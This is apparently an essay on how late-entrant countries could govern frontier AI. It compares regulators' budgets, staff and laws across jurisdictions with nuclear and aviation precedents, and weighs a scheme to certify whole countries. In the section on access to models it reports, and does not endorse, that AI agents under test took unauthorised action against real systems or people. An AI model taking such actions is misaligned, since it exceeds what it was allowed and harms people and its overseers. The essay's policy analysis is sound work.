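Britain has many AI rules, but few of them apply to the companies that build models. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the laws, guidance and draft bills of 19 countries and the EU. They found 44 relevant provisions in the UK, 12 of them binding. The binding provisions came from laws on online safety and crime, and none placed a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. The government announced new measures in October in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that these include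 changes to legislation and to how Britain responds to incidents.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, runs a filing system that includes compulsory security assessments. Asia Society describes this system as the main way for generative AI services to get clearance. The regulator can therefore keep an unregistered service off the market, which neither the American nor the British testing institute can do.

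#### Money and staff

The US testing centre, CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its parent agency, NIST, received $1.85 billion, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), so the centre's share was about 0.5%.

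The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the centre's funding nearer $15 million because it counts a temporary loan. It estimates the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it, and $26 million for a minimal version. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. IFP assumes each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computing power. Matching Britain's spending as a share of the government's total budget would take $850 million.

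The EU's AI Office is larger but has a wider job. Forty of its 140 staff work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Christoph cites a recommendation for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, which is four times as many if both figures cover the same work. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) indicates that the Commission has been hiring, and a panel of 60 independent experts advises the office. China's spending is harder to add up because several ministries, standards bodies and research institutes share the work.

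#### Access to models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let the US centre test advanced models, but the agreements are voluntary. Access is also uneven within the government. The Department of Energy's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret environment since April 2024 to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. But IFP reports that the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure from cyberattack still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release.

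Chinese institutes have good relations with the leading Chinese companies, but Asia Society sees no sign that their testers have worked inside the laboratories as closely as American testers have. CnAISDA, the network behind the revised Chinese safety commitments, doesn't test models itself, although several of its members do.

Testing also requires a secure environment. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. The institute is one of the world's most experienced government testers. A new institute that tested equally capable agents with weaker containment could cause the kind of incident it was meant to prevent.

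#### Independence

In April 2026 the White House pushed out the US centre's new director after four days because of his earlier work at Anthropic. His successor resigned within months, and the centre still had no permanent head in November. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office (carried by ABC News). Critics fear that officials could soften findings to suit the technology industry, while others think the move could bring the centre more attention and money. In June a House committee voted to establish the centre in law, which could make it harder for one administration to reshape (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

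An agency with few staff must also borrow expertise from the industry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test of whether models help novices with dangerous chemistry. The government chose the subject, and Scale AI, a private company, developed 600 questions with the centre and ran them on about 30 models. The models answered most questions even when they recognised that the information could be used for harm.

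That is a useful finding, and keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on them. But Scale also builds testing systems for private companies and hopes to sell the government more tests. A new host country that depended on such a contractor would need someone on its own staff who could tell whether the tests were any good.

The British institute is part of a government department that also wants good relations with AI companies. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. China's regulator is powerful partly because it is close to the Communist Party's leadership, so it can stand up to companies but not to the party.

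Asia Society says the American and Chinese systems share a weakness, which it calls an "expertise-authority gap." The people who best understand the models can't make decisions about them, and the agencies that can make decisions lack specialists. Schwab and colleagues found a similar problem elsewhere. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions they studied have an AI safety institute or a similar body, but only the EU's AI Office has enforcement powers.

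### Strong law with weak practice, and the reverse problem

Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models but came last in the AI Safety Index, so strict law doesn't guarantee good company practice. Timing is part of the explanation, because the index's evidence stops two months before the AI Office could fine a company or compel it to hand over documents. Schwab and colleagues report that Mistral's models fall below the frontier on estimated training compute, so the company may not have looked like an urgent case. If Mistral still has no safety framework after a year of enforcement, that would be much stronger evidence that the law isn't working.

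China's regulators are experienced, but mostly with problems other than weapons and loss of control. Sheehan explains that the country's early AI rules aimed to stop AI from disrupting the government's control of online information. Officials then used the same registration and testing system for new purposes, including labels on AI-generated content, strict rules for companion chatbots and the first safeguards for AI agents. In September 2025, a national standards committee added weapons and loss of control to its safety guidance, along with a system for grading risks. Such guidance doesn't require companies to test for these risks, however.

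The Chinese case is still encouraging for new hosts in one respect, because it shows that a regulator that already registers models and receives test results can add a test for bioweapon knowledge without designing a whole system. The regulator would need biologists and people skilled at drawing out a model's full capabilities, but companies would already be used to filing.

### South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and India

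The table gives Schwab and colleagues' findings for three countries that might host late entrants, with the UK for comparison.

| Country | Relevant provisions | Binding provisions | Must developers assess risks by law? | AI-specific bodies that can enforce rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 16 | 8 | Yes | 0 |
| United Arab Emirates | 32 | 2 | No | 2 |
| India | 20 | 1 | No | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 44 | 12 | No | 0 |

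South Korea has the fewest provisions but the most useful law. Its 2025 framework act is the only one in the sample, apart from the EU's, that requires developers across the whole economy to assess and manage risks. It is less clear whether the act also requires them to test their models. Schwab and colleagues count it as doing so in their detailed analysis, but in their abstract they credit only the EU with such a requirement.

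The Korean act also has gaps. Its duties for the most powerful models apply only if a model took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, is state of the art and could have severe effects, so they would not cover any new model trained under a cap of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵. The act lists risks to infrastructure, health, basic rights and financial stability, but no catastrophic dangers such as bioweapons or loss of control. It also exempts AI developed solely for defence or national security.

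The UAE has the opposite combination. It created a federal authority for AI and data in June 2026, and Schwab and colleagues find that both this authority and an older AI council can enforce rules. But the country's only binding provisions on general-purpose AI come from the data protection rules of a financial free zone in Dubai, and it has no system for reporting serious incidents. Keeping regulators independent of AI companies could also be difficult. When Abu Dhabi set up the AI council in 2024, its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, also chaired G42, the country's leading AI company.

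India's single binding provision comes from its rules for online platforms. The rest is guidance and strategy, although some of it addresses the right problems. India's 2025 guidelines mention testing whether people can stop or override a system, and Australia is the only other jurisdiction in the sample that mentions this. India also has far more engineers to recruit from than the UAE.

Counting laws can underestimate how much control a government has. Japan has no binding AI law in the sample, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Banks in the UAE also follow the central bank's guidance on AI because they could lose their licences if they ignored it. A government that owns part of a company, supplies its electricity or controls its data centre could probably stop a training run without any AI law, though it might not want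 to.

In a sample of twenty jurisdictions, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted some of the most demanding duties for AI developers, though none of the drafts had passed by July 2026. Countries with larger AI industries mostly preferred voluntary rules. This pattern might be a coincidence, and the sample is too small to tell. But if having an AI industry makes governments more lenient, a new host might plan strict rules and then relax them once it had an AI company of its own to protect. That would be a reason to settle the rules before the developer arrives.

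### How new countries took up nuclear power

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has advised newcomers to nuclear power on this problem for decades. Its Milestones approach, first published in 2007, divides preparation into three phases. A country first studies what nuclear power would require, then prepares to sign a contract for a plant, then builds the plant and gets ready to run it. At the end of each phase, the country checks its progress on 19 subjects, including law, regulation, staff, money, emergency planning and waste. It can invite foreign experts to review the results. The IAEA expects the process to take 10 to 15 years.

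The UAE took about 12 years to build its first plant, at Barakah on the Gulf coast:

- **April 2008:** The government publishes its nuclear policy, which promises an independent regulator.
- **September 2009:** A new law creates the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR).
- **December 2009:** A South Korean group wins a contract of about $20 billion to build four reactors.
- **July 2012:** FANR licenses construction of the first two.
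- **February 2020:** FANR licenses the first reactor to operate, and it starts up that August.
- **September 2024:** The fourth reactor enters commercial service.

The regulator was set up only three months before the contract, but it had almost three years before construction began and more than ten before a reactor started. The UAE used that time to bring in experience from abroad. FANR's first director general, William Travers, had been the most senior staff official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and many of its early specialists were also foreign. They trained Emirati staff to replace them over time. The government chose a reactor design that South Korea was already building, so FANR could draw on the Korean regulator's safety review.

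FANR also did not relax its requirements when the project ran late. The builders finished the first reactor in 2018, but the company that would run it needed more time to train its operators, and FANR did not license it for about two more years. Leaving a plant of that size idle is extremely expensive, so this is good evidence that a new regulator can resist pressure, at least when a wealthy government backs it.

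The Philippines fared much worse. Work on its Bataan plant began in 1976, when the same government commission promoted and regulated nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the government stopped construction and ordered an inquiry, which found serious safety problems. Builders finished the plant in the mid-1980s at a cost of more than $2 billion. A new government mothballed it in 1986 amid allegations of corruption and alarm over Chernobyl, and it has never produced electricity. The Philippines did not pass a law creating a separate nuclear regulator until 2025.

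These two cases suggest that a newcomer can import much of the expertise it lacks, and that it is better off doing so before construction starts. They can't prove that an early, independent regulator explains their different outcomes, because the UAE was also richer, started thirty years later and had the IAEA's guide to follow.

### How aviation audits countries

Aviation spread to nearly every country, including many that could barely afford a regulator. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum standards and since 1999 has audited whether governments can enforce them. Its inspectors review each country's aviation law, its licensing, its supervision of airlines and airports, and whether officials fix problems they find. If a country seems unable to oversee part of its industry properly, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern".

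ICAO has to leave punishment to its members. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how the US aviation regulator does its own checks against ICAO's standards and can stop a failing country's airlines from operating in the United States. Countries can also act alone, as Britain did in 2015 when it stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt after a Russian airliner crashed soon after take-off from there.

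A bad audit can bring help as well as restrictions. After ICAO found serious problems in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and France, Britain and Singapore provided courses. ICAO later considered the concern resolved.

Airline death rates still vary greatly between countries. In 2024 Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared three groups of countries from 2018 to 2022. In the safest group, which includes the United States, the EU and China, about one passenger died for every 80 million boardings. The rate was almost the same in a second group, which includes South Korea, the UAE and India. In the rest of the world it was about 36 times as high as in the safest group, or roughly one death for every 2 million boardings.

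The second group's record shows that newer aviation countries can become about as safe as established ones. But a single crash can change these figures a lot. A Jeju Air crash in South Korea in December 2024 and an Air India crash in June 2025 together killed more than 400 people.

It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from ICAO's audits. Countries with good audit results tend to have fewer accidents, but they also tend to be richer, with newer aircraft and better airports. They buy most of those aircraft from a handful of manufacturers whose home regulators have already approved the designs, which means much of their safety comes from abroad. After decades of international audits, a large gap remains between the first two groups and the third.

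### What carries over to AI

A new host for AI could copy much of what the UAE did for nuclear power. It could create a regulator before any developer reached the capped level, keep it separate from the ministry that promotes AI, and hire people from organizations such as AISI. It could also accept conditions in return for technology. The UAE agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess nuclear fuel as part of its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, and an incumbent country could ask for similar promises before exporting chips.

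Hiring staff for AI oversight would be harder than it was for nuclear power. In 2009 the UAE could choose from people who had spent their careers inspecting reactors. The British and American AI institutes date only from 2023, and AI companies compete for the same specialists. A rich country could probably recruit thirty good people, but if ten new hosts tried at once, they would mostly take staff from each other and from the established institutes.

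The largest difference is speed. A follower that started at a tenth of the cap might need only seventeen months to reach it. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its AI Office gained the power to fine model developers two years later. If a new host's law came into force when its developer started, and the host moved at the EU's pace, it could not fine the developer until about seven months after the developer reached the cap. The delay would be longer if the host still had to pass the law, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021.

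A regulator also needs to work quickly once it opens. FANR took about a year and a half to license the construction of two reactors of a known design. Suppose an AI regulator needs three months to review a model and its companies submit a new one every two months. After two years it will have received 12 models and reviewed 8. To keep up, it would have to hire more people, examine some models only lightly, or license a company's methods instead of each model.

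A cap could give new host countries more time to build oversight. The inspectors in MIRI's proposal could refuse to permit large runs until the host country had a working regulator, and Plan A's monitored campuses could open on the same condition. The agreement would then set the pace of entry, much as FANR did by withholding a licence. Without such a rule, a developer could arrive years before anyone was ready to supervise it.

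However long it had to prepare, a new AI regulator would lack the knowledge that nuclear regulators start with. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as losing its cooling water or power supply, so a regulator can ask for calculations showing what would happen next. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways an AI agent can fail, and the unauthorised actions that companies and AISI reported in 2026 surprised experienced testers.

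The laws reflect this uncertainty. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on testing AI, but most name a type of test without saying what result would count as a pass, so a new regulator could copy all the documents containing them and still not know when to refuse a release. Ninety of the provisions let the organisation responsible for a model or system test it itself. Only two, both European, mention measuring how much a model helps a person beyond what they could already do. One is in the EU's code and the other is in AISI's published approach.

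Finally, aviation regulators can count crashes. A country with poor oversight will usually have more of them, which gives other governments a reason to act. AI catastrophes will probably be too rare to compare countries this way, so a weak AI regulator might look as good as a strong one for years. Reports of smaller incidents could partly serve the same purpose as crash counts, but half of the jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' sample have no rule of their own requiring serious AI incidents to be reported.

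### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues propose an international AI organisation modelled partly on ICAO. It would certify countries, not companies. To pass, a country would have to put agreed minimum standards into its own law and show that it could reliably enforce them. One version would require licences for three things:

- developing and releasing a model trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ FLOP
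- running a company that trains models above a certain size
- operating a data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips

Trade restrictions would enforce the certificate. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries or to export AI chips to them, and would have to write these restrictions into their own laws to keep their certificates. Punishment would therefore be automatic unless countries agreed to change the rules, whereas under most agreements somebody has to volunteer to punish a violator, and everyone would rather leave it to someone else. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties linked to trade are much more likely than others to achieve their aims.

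Certifying the country also closes a loophole. If importers checked only individual products, a company could prepare careful safety documents for its European customers and supply the same model elsewhere with hardly any. Under this proposal, all the company's work would have to meet the standard, because importers would be assessing its government's oversight.

The proposal works best against companies that need foreign chips and foreign customers. It would be much less effective against a late entrant that published its weights, since people could download the model without buying anything. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. Export limits on chips would probably matter more than import rules in that case, but only until the company had enough chips.

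Powerful countries might also refuse to let foreigners assess them, or use the assessments to spy on each other. This would be less of a problem if national regulators dealt with the companies and the international body examined the regulators. But if one very large market left the system, others might follow, and the automatic punishment would stop working.

#### The objection that it shuts out poorer countries

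A poorer country might have sensible rules and still fail because it couldn't afford to enforce them. It could then lose access to chips, and its start-ups could lose foreign customers even if they had done nothing unsafe. Trager and colleagues accept that many smaller or less developed states couldn't feasibly set up a regulator like the ones they expect in the United States and China.

One proposal is for countries to share the work of oversight. At a government's request, the international body would inspect that country's AI companies, help train its officials and send experts. The government would still have to pass the laws and impose the penalties. Using IFP's American estimates as a rough guide, ten countries that each built a minimal testing centre would spend $26 million a year each. If they shared one fully equipped centre costing $84 million a year, each would pay $8.4 million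 and get better tests. Sharing would also let several countries draw on the same scarce specialists.

This answers the complaint about cost better than the complaint about power. Trager and colleagues suggest giving the most advanced AI countries a greater say on the organisation's board, partly because those countries might not join otherwise. Poorer members would then have to meet standards written mostly by richer ones. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI is a recent precedent. Schwab and colleagues note that no African state, and none from South or Southeast Asia, took part in negotiating it. Trager and colleagues would reserve places for countries without frontier developers, but how much influence those places gave would depend on the voting rules.

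Fairness would also mean applying the test to every country. The United States has no federal law requiring developers to test their models, and its testing centre is small, so it might not currently qualify for a certificate. Other countries could hardly cut it off, because they need its chips and models. If the organisation certified the United States anyway but rejected Kenya for having too few inspectors, poorer countries would be right to call the system unfair and would have less reason to take its standards seriously.

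Under a gentler version, uncertified countries could keep buying finished models and renting ordinary computing power, but they couldn't host the largest training runs until they had a working regulator or had accepted the shared inspectors. Trager and colleagues also want an international body to spread the benefits of AI widely, so countries would lose less by waiting. Poorer countries would still enter the industry later than richer ones, but accepting the shared inspectors would let them enter without first building something like AISI.
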